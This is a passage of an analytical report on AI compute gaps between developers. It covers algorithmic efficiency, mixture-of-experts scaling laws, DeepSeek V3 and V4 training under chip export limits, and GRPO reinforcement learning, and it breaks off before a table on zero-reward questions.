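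Pilz and colleagues conclude that large developers usually stay ahead. This conclusion assumes only that more money buys better performance, so it doesn't show how far ahead those developers stay. Pilz and colleagues drew their curves as illustrations and make no claims about the slopes, so their theory is compatible with both scale-invariant and scale-dependent gains.

In early 2025 an Epoch AI essay applied the distinction to DeepSeek-V3. The model's main innovations should also improve the very largest models, so they have a strong performance effect and give leading companies a reason to buy more chips. The essay argued that distillation mostly has an access effect, which helps followers without moving the frontier but can't take them beyond it.

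### How long the delay lasts

A developer with constant compute can reach a fixed capability by waiting for algorithms to become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the necessary compute would wait 2.1 years. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, and at the top of that range the wait would be about seven months.

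These waits are too short if a large part of the measured progress came from developers using more compute. Forethought calculates that efficiency relative to LSTMs doubled about every 7 months at the growing compute of leading models, but only about every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. A tenfold gain takes 23 months at the first rate and 43 at the second. A smaller developer that already has transformers could wait much longer, unless somebody finds another improvement as large as the transformer.

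For very small training runs, hardware may have mattered more than algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved perhaps 20-fold over a decade at 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with 32-fold for hardware under Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware restrictions can slow progress but can't stop it, because some methods help at every amount of compute. This conclusion is sound for progress towards a fixed capability, but it doesn't show that a restricted developer would catch up, since unrestricted developers can use the same methods.

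### Does the remaining gap stop mattering?

Premise 4 is false wherever performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Leaders can't improve much on that, so everyone else catches up.

Three members of the MIT team behind the LSTM experiments have argued that something similar will happen to language models in general. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, for both. If g is the product of these two shared rates, s is the growth in the leader's spending and a is the scaling exponent, the difference between their losses peaks after

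t = ln(ln(g·s)/ln g) / (a·ln s)

years. With their exponent of 0.155, the peak comes after 3.3 years. After that the difference shrinks towards zero, even though the leader's compute advantage keeps growing exponentially. Both models are running out of reducible loss. A smaller exponent delays the peak, and with the 0.057 from Kaplan and colleagues' older scaling law it comes after nine years.

In the same model, the ratio of the smaller developer's reducible loss to the leader's never stops rising. It is 1.9 at 3.3 years, when the difference in loss peaks and the leader has about 70 times as much compute. Whether the "meek" developer catches up therefore depends on whether users care about the difference in loss or the ratio.

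In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, another paper from the MIT group, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) turn this into a general rule. They call a performance measure "meek" if the gap eventually closes even as differences in compute grow exponentially, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Every measure with an upper limit is meek. One without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), which is itself very slow. The rule also requires some mild conditions on the shape of the curve.

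The same ability can be meek by one measure and mighty by another. Suppose a task consists of many steps and a model must get every step right. With an error rate of ε per step, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/ε steps. Now let the larger developer's model always make half as many errors as the smaller one's:

| Error rates per step | Difference in error rate | Task lengths at 50% success | Difference in task length |
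|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5 points | 69 and 139 steps | about 70 steps |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.005 points | 6,900 and 13,900 steps | about 7,000 steps |

The difference in error rates has almost vanished, while the difference in task length is a hundred times larger. Users will therefore notice which model they are using if they want to hand over a month of work, but hardly at all if they ask for short answers and check each one.

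A scale-dependent gain raises the scaling exponent, which according to Fogelson and colleagues has the same effect as faster growth in the leader's spending. It can widen the gap for years, but on "meek" measures the gap still eventually narrows as long as the smaller developer's hardware or algorithms keep improving.

Scale-dependent gains can permanently widen the gap between two developers when the gap is measured in capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one capability score, which rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. A scale-invariant gain leaves the distance between the developers' scores unchanged, while a scale-dependent gain increases it. If such a score tracked the logarithm of reducible loss, the switch from LSTMs to transformers would have increased that distance by 39%.

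Competition can also make tiny differences in performance decisive. A cheap smartphone can now beat any human at chess, so even the smallest developers have caught up completely for that purpose. But when two chess programs play each other, the slightly better one is still more likely to win. Pilz and colleagues expect the same in financial trading and in court, where the reward goes to whoever beats the opponent.

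## Mixture-of-experts models and scale

Every serious developer switched from LSTMs to transformers years ago, but the switch from dense to mixture-of-experts models is recent. Most leading open models now use the mixture-of-experts design. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that it gives a constant twofold gain. Other researchers have estimated gains that are several times larger and grow with compute, which would give the biggest training runs an extra advantage.

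### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

In each layer of a transformer, a feed-forward network follows the attention mechanism and processes each token separately. These networks hold most of the model's parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many networks of the same size or smaller, called experts.

Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, describe a typical design in detail. In 26 of the model's 27 layers there are 64 "routed" experts and two "shared" ones. Each of these layers handles a token in four steps:

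1. The router, a small matrix of parameters, turns the token's internal representation (a list of 2,048 numbers) into 64 scores, one for each routed expert.
2. The layer selects the six experts with the highest scores and skips the other 58.
3. The six experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.
4. The two shared experts, which process every token, add their output too.

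Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts then get most of the training, while the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. To balance the load, the developers add an adjustable number to each expert's score. After each training step, they raise it for experts that received too few tokens and lower it for those that received too many. This adjustment affects only which experts the layer selects, not how much weight their outputs get.

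An expert in this model has about 8.7 million parameters. A layer stores 66 experts (571 million parameters) but uses only eight of them (69 million parameters) for any one token. Including attention, the whole model has 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active for each token. Memory depends on total parameters and compute on active parameters, so pretraining on 7.1 trillion tokens took about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 6.8 × 10²³ for a dense model with 16 billion parameters.

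### Gains that grow with compute

Researchers once expected the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models to disappear at large sizes. In 2022 Clark and colleagues trained models of many sizes on the same 130 billion tokens and concluded that dense models would do better once models were large enough. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, attributed this conclusion to the fixed amount of data. Larger models need more text, and too little text hurts mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones.

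Krajewski and colleagues varied the amount of data and also the granularity G, the number of small experts into which they split each full-sized one. They ran over 100 experiments, with 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters and 16 to 130 billion tokens, and fitted

L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the total number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, c is the irreducible loss, and the other letters are fitted constants. Finer experts reduce the loss, with diminishing returns.

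They compared this formula with one for dense models and calculated a gain of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP and more than 40 at 10²⁵. A model at the top of both tested ranges would have used only about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the first figure is slightly beyond the tested range and the second is an extrapolation by a factor of more than 100,000. Even if both figures are right, the gain grows slowly, doubling over five orders of magnitude of compute. This corresponds to C^0.06, compared with C^0.28 for the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

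Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and fitted a formula for the gain itself:

gain = Â^(a + d·log C + β·log G + γ·(log G)²)

The main variable is the activation ratio, the share of a layer's experts that process each token. Â is this ratio plus a small constant, which makes the benefit level off in extremely sparse models. Since  is below 1, a more negative exponent means a larger gain. The fitted d is −0.076, so the exponent becomes more negative and the gain rises as compute increases.

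The experiments covered about 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. For a model that uses 3.1% of its experts, with a granularity of 12, the formula predicts a gain of just over 7 at 10²² FLOP, about 30 times the compute of the largest run. (The published constants give this result with base 10 for log C and base 2 for log G.) The same formula gives 4.6 at 10²⁰ FLOP, so the gain grows roughly as C^0.1. At that rate, a tenfold compute gap between two developers would become a gap of about 12.6-fold in dense-model compute, much less than the 24-fold gap that the switch from LSTMs produced.

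Tian and colleagues tested the prediction by training a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model used about a seventh of the compute, but the final losses differed by less than 0.01, and it scored slightly higher on average across a set of benchmarks (45.5 against 44.0). This result is good evidence that the gain can be large, but a single comparison is not good evidence that the gain grows with scale.

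### Comparing models of the same total size

Gundlach and colleagues assumed a twofold gain, which is a rough upper limit from earlier papers, some of which found less. They did not test it because routing and load balancing are hard to get right in very small models. They acknowledge that newer ways of choosing the number of experts might give scale-dependent gains.

*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) compared models with the same total parameters as well as the same training compute. At 2 billion parameters, the best mixture-of-experts model, which used 20% of its parameters for each token, beat a dense model trained with the same 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP and came close to one trained with 1.8 times as much. Interpolating between the two dense models gives a compute gain of about 1.4 times. At 7 billion parameters, a mixture-of-experts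 model did better on every type of benchmark than a dense model trained with 1.9 times as much compute.

Li and colleagues found that models using less than about 15% of their parameters performed worse than dense ones, whereas Tian and colleagues found that using a smaller share of the experts always helped, down to 0.8%. The results are compatible because the two studies held different quantities fixed. Li and colleagues fixed total parameters, so sparser models used less computation per token, and eventually too little. Tian and colleagues fixed computation per token and added experts, so their sparser models were also much larger. Their result applies to a developer with spare memory, and Li and colleagues' 20% optimum applies to one whose memory is full.

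| Source | Estimated gain over a dense model | Training compute | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | 20, rising to over 40 | 10²⁰ to 10²⁵ FLOP | Total parameters may grow |
| Tian and colleagues | 4.6, rising to 7 | 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP | Total parameters may grow |
| Li and colleagues | About 1.4 | 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Same total parameters |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2 | Any | Assumed from earlier papers |

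The first two estimates differ by a factor of four at 10²⁰ FLOP, even though both let total parameters grow. Tian and colleagues suggest several reasons. Their basic design used one in 32 routed experts, while that of Krajewski and colleagues used one in 64, and the two teams defined granularity differently. Tian and colleagues also adjusted the learning rate and batch size for each amount of compute, while Krajewski and colleagues used the same settings throughout. If those settings suited the dense models less well than the mixture-of-experts models, Krajewski and colleagues would have overestimated the gain.

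The measured gain also depends on the number of tokens per active parameter. According to Tian and colleagues' formulas, the best mixture-of-experts model at 10²² FLOP needs about 1.8 times as many tokens as the best dense model and uses correspondingly less compute per token. Training both models on the number of tokens that is best for the dense model therefore understates the gain.

### Does the gain really grow?

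A 2026 scaling law from Amazon casts some doubt on the growth. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted about 150 training runs of up to 8.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, with as many as 79 billion total parameters, using the formula

L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + j/((1−S)^δ · N^γ · G^η)

S is the sparsity, the share of parameters that stay inactive for each token. At every compute budget examined, the formula predicts the lowest loss for the sparsest models in the range, with S around 0.98, which agrees with Tian and colleagues. But the formula also implies that the gain from sparsity slowly shrinks as compute grows. With a granularity of 4, going from 70% to 95% inactive parameters gives a gain of about 2.9 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 2.4 at 10²².

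The decline comes from the term c/(1−S)^λ, which gives sparser models a higher irreducible loss. That higher loss is suspicious for the same reason as in the optimiser comparison. Sarkar and colleagues also report that their data do not determine most of the constants individually. Their law is therefore weak evidence for a shrinking gain, even though it fits the measured losses very closely. This shows that we can learn little about the trend from runs below 10²¹ FLOP.

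Theory doesn't settle whether the gain grows with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) discusses conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law and not its exponents, which would make the gain independent of scale. The constant factor of 2 is probably too low for a developer with plenty of memory, given the sevenfold gain in a direct test. Treating the factor as constant is easier to defend, because even the estimates that increase with scale do so slowly.

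### Costs that a FLOP count leaves out

All these gains are savings in arithmetic only. A mixture-of-experts model also needs enough memory to hold every expert, because the next token might use any of them. One of the models that Sarkar and colleagues trained has 250 billion parameters, 8.5 billion of which are active for each token. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 500 gigabytes, compared with 17 for a dense model that does the same amount of arithmetic per token. The Nvidia B200 chips they used each have 179 gigabytes of usable memory, so the dense model's weights fit on one chip, while the larger model's weights need three. Training takes several times more memory, since the optimiser stores extra numbers for every parameter.

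When the experts are spread over several chips, the chips must send every token to its chosen experts in each layer and then send the results back. In a standard design, they have to wait for both transfers. Liu and colleagues rearranged the connections between layers so that the chips could do other calculations during the transfers, which made pretraining 12.7% faster.

Chips also run small experts inefficiently, because they are much slower per operation on many small matrix multiplications than on a few large ones. If a batch has t tokens and the router chooses k of E experts for each token, an expert receives tk/E tokens on average. With two of 128 experts chosen, a batch of 8,192 tokens gives each expert an average of only 128 tokens.

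Sarkar and colleagues combined these overheads in a model of training time. For 512 GPUs, it predicts that the sparsest designs take up to 1.7 times as long per FLOP as the least sparse, and that designs with the finest experts take up to 2.7 times as long as those with the coarsest. In real training runs, they compared the 250-billion-parameter model with one about half its size. During much of training, the smaller model had a lower loss for the same FLOP, but later in the run the larger one had a lower loss for the same chip time because it kept the chips busier.

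Serving the finished model has a similar problem. To generate a token, a chip must read the necessary weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. A dense model handling 64 users at once reads each weight once and uses it for all 64. In a layer that chooses six of 64 experts for each token, the same 64 users give each expert only six tokens on average, so each weight read serves about a tenth as many tokens. The developer would need nearly 700 simultaneous users to supply every expert with 64 tokens. A popular chatbot has that many, but a small company's product may not.

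Finally, the best mixture-of-experts model in the 2-billion-parameter comparison needed 4.6 times as many tokens of text as the dense one to use the same compute. Li and colleagues tried repeating a smaller collection of text instead. With 7 billion parameters, this barely affected the loss but seriously damaged factual knowledge. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 32.9% to 24.6%, about what random guessing would give and below the dense model's 31.3%.

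### Who can afford sparsity

A developer with many chips, fast connections between them and a large number of users can meet all these requirements more easily. Available memory acts somewhat like a threshold above which sparse models become the better choice. A laboratory with a handful of chips may have to train a small dense model because the better sparse one doesn't fit in memory, even if the laboratory has enough compute to train it.

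Past that point, developers with more hardware do not seem to need more sparsity. When Sarkar and colleagues searched for the best model under a fixed number of chips and days, the best sparsity stayed between about 91% and 96% for clusters of 128 to 1,024 GPUs, with no steady upward trend. DeepSeek-V3, at 94.5%, is in the same range. On larger clusters, the best models had more active parameters instead. Fast connections also need not cover a whole cluster, because spreading a layer's experts over more chips helped up to the eight GPUs in a single server and hurt beyond that. These results come mostly from predictions for one type of server, but they suggest that a medium-sized developer can get most of the benefit of mixture-of-experts models.

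Sparsity lets such a developer improve performance by using more memory instead of more arithmetic. If the developer has enough memory and fast enough links but few operations per second, even a twofold gain halves the arithmetic it needs to reach a given loss. Sparsity is less useful to a developer whose chips also have too little memory or slow connections, unless its engineers can reduce the data traffic.

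## DeepSeek-V3 and V4: efficiency under chip limits

DeepSeek's engineers had to reduce data traffic between chips because of the chips they could buy. The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, which American companies were using at the time, but exchanges data with neighbouring chips at less than half the speed. Nvidia had slowed the links to comply with US export rules. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 2,048 H800s in less than two months.

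Pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and accounted for nearly all of the reported cost, which DeepSeek breaks down by stage:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Besides the earlier experiments, these figures leave out wages, data and the training of R1, which generated reasoning examples for V3's fine-tuning. In experiments on just two of V3's features, DeepSeek trained four models with about 21 billion active parameters on 540 to 578 billion tokens each, and four smaller ones with 2.4 billion active parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens each. By the 6ND rule, these eight runs used about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 11% of V3's pretraining compute.

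### The comparison with Llama 3.1

V3's reputation for efficiency rests largely on a comparison with Llama 3.1 405B, a dense open model that Meta released in July 2024. Meta reported using 30.84 million H100 hours to train it, 11 times as many chip-hours as V3 used. V3 did better than Llama on most benchmarks before post-training, but these figures alone don't show that DeepSeek was 11 times more efficient.

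Meta trained Llama's 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 11.5 times V3's pretraining compute. Dividing each model's FLOP by its chip-hours gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip for both. DeepSeek therefore used fewer chip-hours because V3 needed less computation, almost entirely because it had fewer active parameters, 37 billion.

Sparsity alone could explain a difference of this size. V3 uses 8 of its 256 routed experts for each token, or 3.1%. In the example with the same share, Tian and colleagues' formula gave a gain of just over 7 at 10²² FLOP, and extending it to V3's compute gives about 12. However, this extrapolates to 10,000 times the compute of their largest run. If the gain from sparsity is only the factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues assumed, most of the difference must have come from elsewhere.

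Training data is one possible explanation for V3's efficiency. DeepSeek increased the share of mathematics and code in V3's training text, and V3 had its biggest leads over Llama in those subjects. It scored 61.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with Llama's 49.0%. But Llama was slightly better at predicting ordinary text from the Pile, a public collection, with a loss of 0.542 bits per byte compared with V3's 0.548. Measured by that loss, V3's compute-equivalent gain over Llama is therefore a little less than 11.5, while a mathematics test would give a larger gain.

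Llama is also a weak baseline, because Meta chose a conventional dense design to keep training stable. V3 did better on most benchmarks than Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but it has about half as many active parameters as Qwen, compared with about an eleventh as many as Llama.

Differences in precision and chip type make the chip-hours hard to compare too. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which the H800 can process about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers that Meta used. V3's training reached about 35% of the chip's 16-bit peak but only 17% of its 8-bit peak. The faster format seems to have roughly made up for the delays from a sparse model and slow links between chips, so DeepSeek trained at the same speed per chip as Meta.

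### What V3's techniques save

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek first used in V2, saves memory when the model is serving users. When the model generates a token, each attention layer compares it with every earlier token. To avoid recalculating the earlier tokens, the server stores two lists of numbers for each one: a key, which is used in the comparison, and a value, which holds the information the layer takes from that token. With long texts and many users, this KV cache can fill the chips' memory.

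Each of V3's 61 layers has 128 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the mechanism. A standard design would store a key and a value of 128 numbers each for every head, or 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores only 576:

1. The layer multiplies the token's internal representation (7,168 numbers) by a matrix that compresses it to 512 numbers, and stores the result.
2. It stores another 64 numbers that encode the token's position.
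3. When it needs the keys and values, it reconstructs them for all the heads from the 512 stored numbers.

With compression, a text of 128,000 tokens takes up 9 gigabytes of memory instead of 512, at two bytes per number. The compression ratio doesn't depend on training compute, and the method does little to make pretraining cheaper. It is most useful to a company with many users who submit long texts.

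Training with 8-bit numbers saves time and memory, but an 8-bit number has only 256 possible values. Software normally fits a large matrix into that range by dividing every entry by one scale factor, so a single unusually large entry pushes the others towards zero. DeepSeek used a separate scale factor for every 128 numbers in a token's representation and for every 128-by-128 block of parameters.

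The H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up the products of 8-bit numbers. In DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. The engineers therefore moved the partial sum to more precise circuits after every 128 products. They also kept sensitive parts of the model, such as the router and the attention calculation, in higher precision.

DeepSeek compared 8-bit and 16-bit training in a small model and in one about the size of V2, which has 236 billion parameters, using around a trillion tokens. The losses differed by less than 0.25%. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, even a 0.25% higher loss would be equivalent to losing only about 5% of the compute, while chips can work up to twice as fast in 8-bit. The gain should be roughly the same at any scale, although rounding errors become harder to control in wider models. It doesn't appear in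 a FLOP count because the number of operations stays the same.

Multi-token prediction trains the model to predict the token after next as well as the next one, using a small extra module that the developer can remove afterwards. DeepSeek tested it on models of two sizes:

| Test | Small model: without → with | Large model: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the Pile (bits per byte) | 0.729 → 0.729 | 0.658 → 0.657 |
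| HumanEval (programming) | 20.7 → 26.8 | 44.5 → 53.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 25.4 → 31.4 | 72.3 → 74.0 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 50.0 → 53.3 | 67.5 → 66.6 |

From the small model to the large one, the benefit grew in programming, shrank in mathematics and disappeared on MMLU. Loss hardly improved. The small model trained on more than twice as many tokens as the large one, so these results don't show how the gain depends on scale.

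DeepSeek compensated for the slow links by overlapping computation with communication. V3 spreads each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, and moving tokens between them takes about as long as the calculations. Without overlap, the chips would be idle about half the time. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, gives each chip two batches of text at once, so it can process one while the data for the other is in transit.

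The engineers also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. A chip sends the token to each of those servers only once over the slower network (50 gigabytes per second), and faster links inside each server (160 gigabytes per second) carry it to the right chips. Managing this traffic uses 20 of the 132 processing units on every H800.

A developer whose model fits on one server doesn't need most of this work. Overlap therefore helps only above a certain cluster size, and it doesn't make a model learn more from each FLOP. But it made up for some of the hardware performance that the export rules had removed.

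### What V3 proved

Because of V3, many people came to believe that clever engineering can get round export controls. Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, suggests that the controls may even have helped Chinese developers, because scarce computing power forced them to find more efficient methods. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, similarly said in April 2026 that researchers who are "limited in compute" come up with "extremely smart algorithms". Huang sells chips and would gain from looser controls, but V3's design supports his point, since DeepSeek's engineers found ways round both the H800's slow links and its imprecise sums.

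V3 is much weaker evidence of what a developer can do without good chips, since DeepSeek had thousands of them. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". US officials and companies accuse DeepSeek of using smuggled chips and training on the outputs of American models. Gordon reports that China's foreign ministry called US claims of large-scale copying "groundless".

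The methods behind V3 are also most useful to developers with plenty of hardware. Its biggest saving in compute comes from sparsity, which requires enough memory for 671 billion parameters, and its communication methods matter only on a large cluster. A laboratory with eight chips could copy the 8-bit arithmetic and multi-token prediction but couldn't train a model like V3.

Another objection is that training gets cheaper every year anyway. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be weaker than the leading American models of a year earlier, by the equivalent of a factor of 2 in compute. Together, these estimates mean that V3 would be on trend if it cost an eighth as much to train as those models. Amodei runs a competitor and supports export controls,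 and the factor of 2 is a rough guess, but his comparison is fairer than one with Llama, which had a conservative design. Llama came out only five months before V3, and a threefold improvement a year would account for a factor of 1.6 over that time. V3 was far ahead of the trend relative to Llama, but perhaps not relative to the best American models.

V3 is therefore good evidence that a compute-constrained developer can reach a recent level of capability with relatively little compute, but poor evidence that it can close the gap permanently, since richer companies can use the same methods.

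### V4 and its successors

DeepSeek later used more compute. It released previews of V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash in April 2026, then released V4.1-Flash in September. The compute figures below use the 6ND rule.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
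| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

V4-Pro took about three times as much pretraining compute as V3. If the chips had run as fast as they did in V3's training, that would be about 7.9 million H800 hours, or $16 million at $2 an hour. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts the model three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning.

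V4-Flash's pretraining took about a quarter less compute than V3's. Even so, before post-training it beat V3.2, a 2025 update of V3 with the same number of parameters, on 17 of 24 benchmarks. DeepSeek credits both better data and a better design, but the results don't show how much each contributed.

V4-Pro, with almost four times V4-Flash's compute, was hardly better on some tests and far better on others. It scored 88.7 on DROP, a reading test, against 88.6 for V4-Flash. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts without letting the model look them up, it scored 55.2 against 30.1. V4-Flash therefore looks like an adequate substitute for the larger model only on tasks that don't require a lot of stored knowledge.

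*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model performed on par with V4-Pro before post-training, with less than half the compute. It had a lower loss than V4-Pro on DeepSeek's private test texts, but V4-Pro scored higher on 12 of the 16 public text benchmarks. V4-Pro led by less than two points on six of those 12, but by 13 points on SimpleQA. DeepSeek used no new post-training algorithm and attributes essentially all the improvement from post-training to more and better practice tasks. Running those tasks required millions of simulated computer environments at once.

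The main design change in V4 reduces the computing resources needed to process long texts. V4-Pro alternates between two kinds of attention layer. The first merges the stored entries of every four tokens into one, then selects the 1,024 merged entries that seem most relevant to the new token. The second merges the entries of every 128 tokens and uses all the merged entries. In a text of a million tokens, the first kind selects from 250,000 merged entries, and the second uses about 7,800. Both also use the last 128 tokens without compression, because recent words usually matter most.

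With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOP that V3.2 needs to generate a token, and 10% of the KV cache. Part of the FLOP reduction arises because DeepSeek counts an operation on lower-precision numbers as a fraction of an 8-bit one. For a short text, where attention takes little compute, V4-Pro should need about a third more FLOP per token than V3.2 because it has more active parameters. Like the gain from latent attention, this gain grows with the length of the text and not with the compute used for training.

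DeepSeek also reduced V4's dependence on fast links between chips. In V4's expert layers, communication takes less time than calculation. DeepSeek split the experts into small groups so that chips can work on one group while data for the next arrives. For V4-Pro, each gigabyte per second of link speed is enough for about 6.1 × 10¹² FLOP per second of calculation. Link speed beyond that ratio brings little benefit, so chips with fast arithmetic but mediocre links can still train or run the model efficiently.

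Some training problems appeared only in V4. V3's training had no unrecoverable jumps in loss, but V4's became unstable when extreme values built up in the expert layers. DeepSeek limited those values and, after a jump, temporarily let the router choose experts using slightly older parameters. Using the older parameters adds about 20% to training time while the fix is active. A developer that trains only small models may never encounter this instability, and would then have no way to test a solution.

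DeepSeek trained most of V4's parameters with Muon, the optimiser whose advantage over AdamW was predicted to disappear at about 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek reports faster learning and better stability but doesn't measure the gain. Its decision to use Muon in a run of almost 10²⁵ FLOP suggests that the prediction was wrong, at least for mixture-of-experts models.

### The chip shortage and Huawei's processors

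When it released V4, DeepSeek admitted that it was short of chips. According to Digital Pakistan, the company said V4-Pro would cost up to 12 times as much as V4-Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity". Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that DeepSeek expected limited throughput until Huawei shipped large numbers of its Ascend 950PR supernodes (big groups of linked AI chips) in the second half of 2026.

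The prices are consistent with a shortage. V4-Pro has 3.8 times as many active parameters as V4-Flash, so the computation per token would justify a price about four times as high. DeepSeek charged about 12 times as much ($3.48 per million output tokens for V4-Pro and $0.28 for V4-Flash). A month later it made a 75% discount on V4-Pro permanent, which reduced the price to about three times V4-Flash's original price. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026) notes that DeepSeek did not say whether a better supply of Huawei chips was the reason. The shortage that DeepSeek described concerned serving, and a company can have too few chips to serve its customers but still have enough for a training run that lasts a few months.

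It is less clear whether DeepSeek also trained V4 on Huawei's chips. Gordon writes that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend processors to train the model. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, citing Reuters, reports only that Huawei confirmed DeepSeek used its chips for part of V4-Flash's training. This narrower account is more credible because Huawei has an incentive to advertise a larger role. "Part" could mean most of the pretraining or only a short stage at the end.

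The evidence for running V4 on Ascend chips is stronger. DeepSeek tested its method for overlapping communication and computation on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, where it made ordinary serving 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) also say that V4's architecture was designed partly for serving on Ascend chips.

In July 2026 a group that included Huawei said it had adjusted all of V4-Pro's parameters in post-training. According to the Shenzhen city government, the work used at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The evidence in the project's technical report, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), is more modest. The engineers tuned the chip software on a V4-Pro training workload, but they ran their post-training experiments on V4-Flash, which has less than a fifth as many parameters.

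Post-training a model of V4-Pro's size would show that Ascend chips have enough memory and fast enough links to hold and update the model. Pretraining is much more demanding because thousands of chips must work together for weeks or months with few failures. Post-training took only 0.2% of V3's chip-hours. Even if each Ascend chip were as fast as DeepSeek's H800s in training V3, 1,000 of them would need about eleven months to pretrain V4-Pro.

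## Reinforcement learning for reasoning: how gains depend on scale

In January 2025, a month after V3, DeepSeek released R1, a model whose reasoning ability came mainly from reinforcement learning. This kind of training took little compute at first, which seemed to help compute-constrained developers, but it works far better on some base models (models fresh from pretraining) than on others, and a good base model takes a lot of compute to train.

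### How the training works

DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm its researchers had introduced in 2024. The technical report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes each training step:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions, 512 answers in all.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. (DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting.)
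3. The software compares each answer with the others to the same question and calculates its advantage, A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).
4. The software adjusts the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

For the last step, let ρ_i be the probability of answer i under the adjusted parameters divided by its probability under the old ones. The adjustment maximises the average over all answers of

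min(ρ_i·A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A_i) − β·D

The clip function keeps ρ_i between 1−ε and 1+ε, which limits how much any one answer can change the model in a step. D measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier copy of itself, and β is a small weight.

If four of the 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect.

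An older algorithm, PPO, uses a second model, usually about as large as the one being trained, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and compute. In DeepSeek's test on mathematics problems, PPO came close to GRPO's results, but only after careful tuning.

### Why the base model matters

If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The table shows how often this happens at different success rates, assuming all questions are equally hard.

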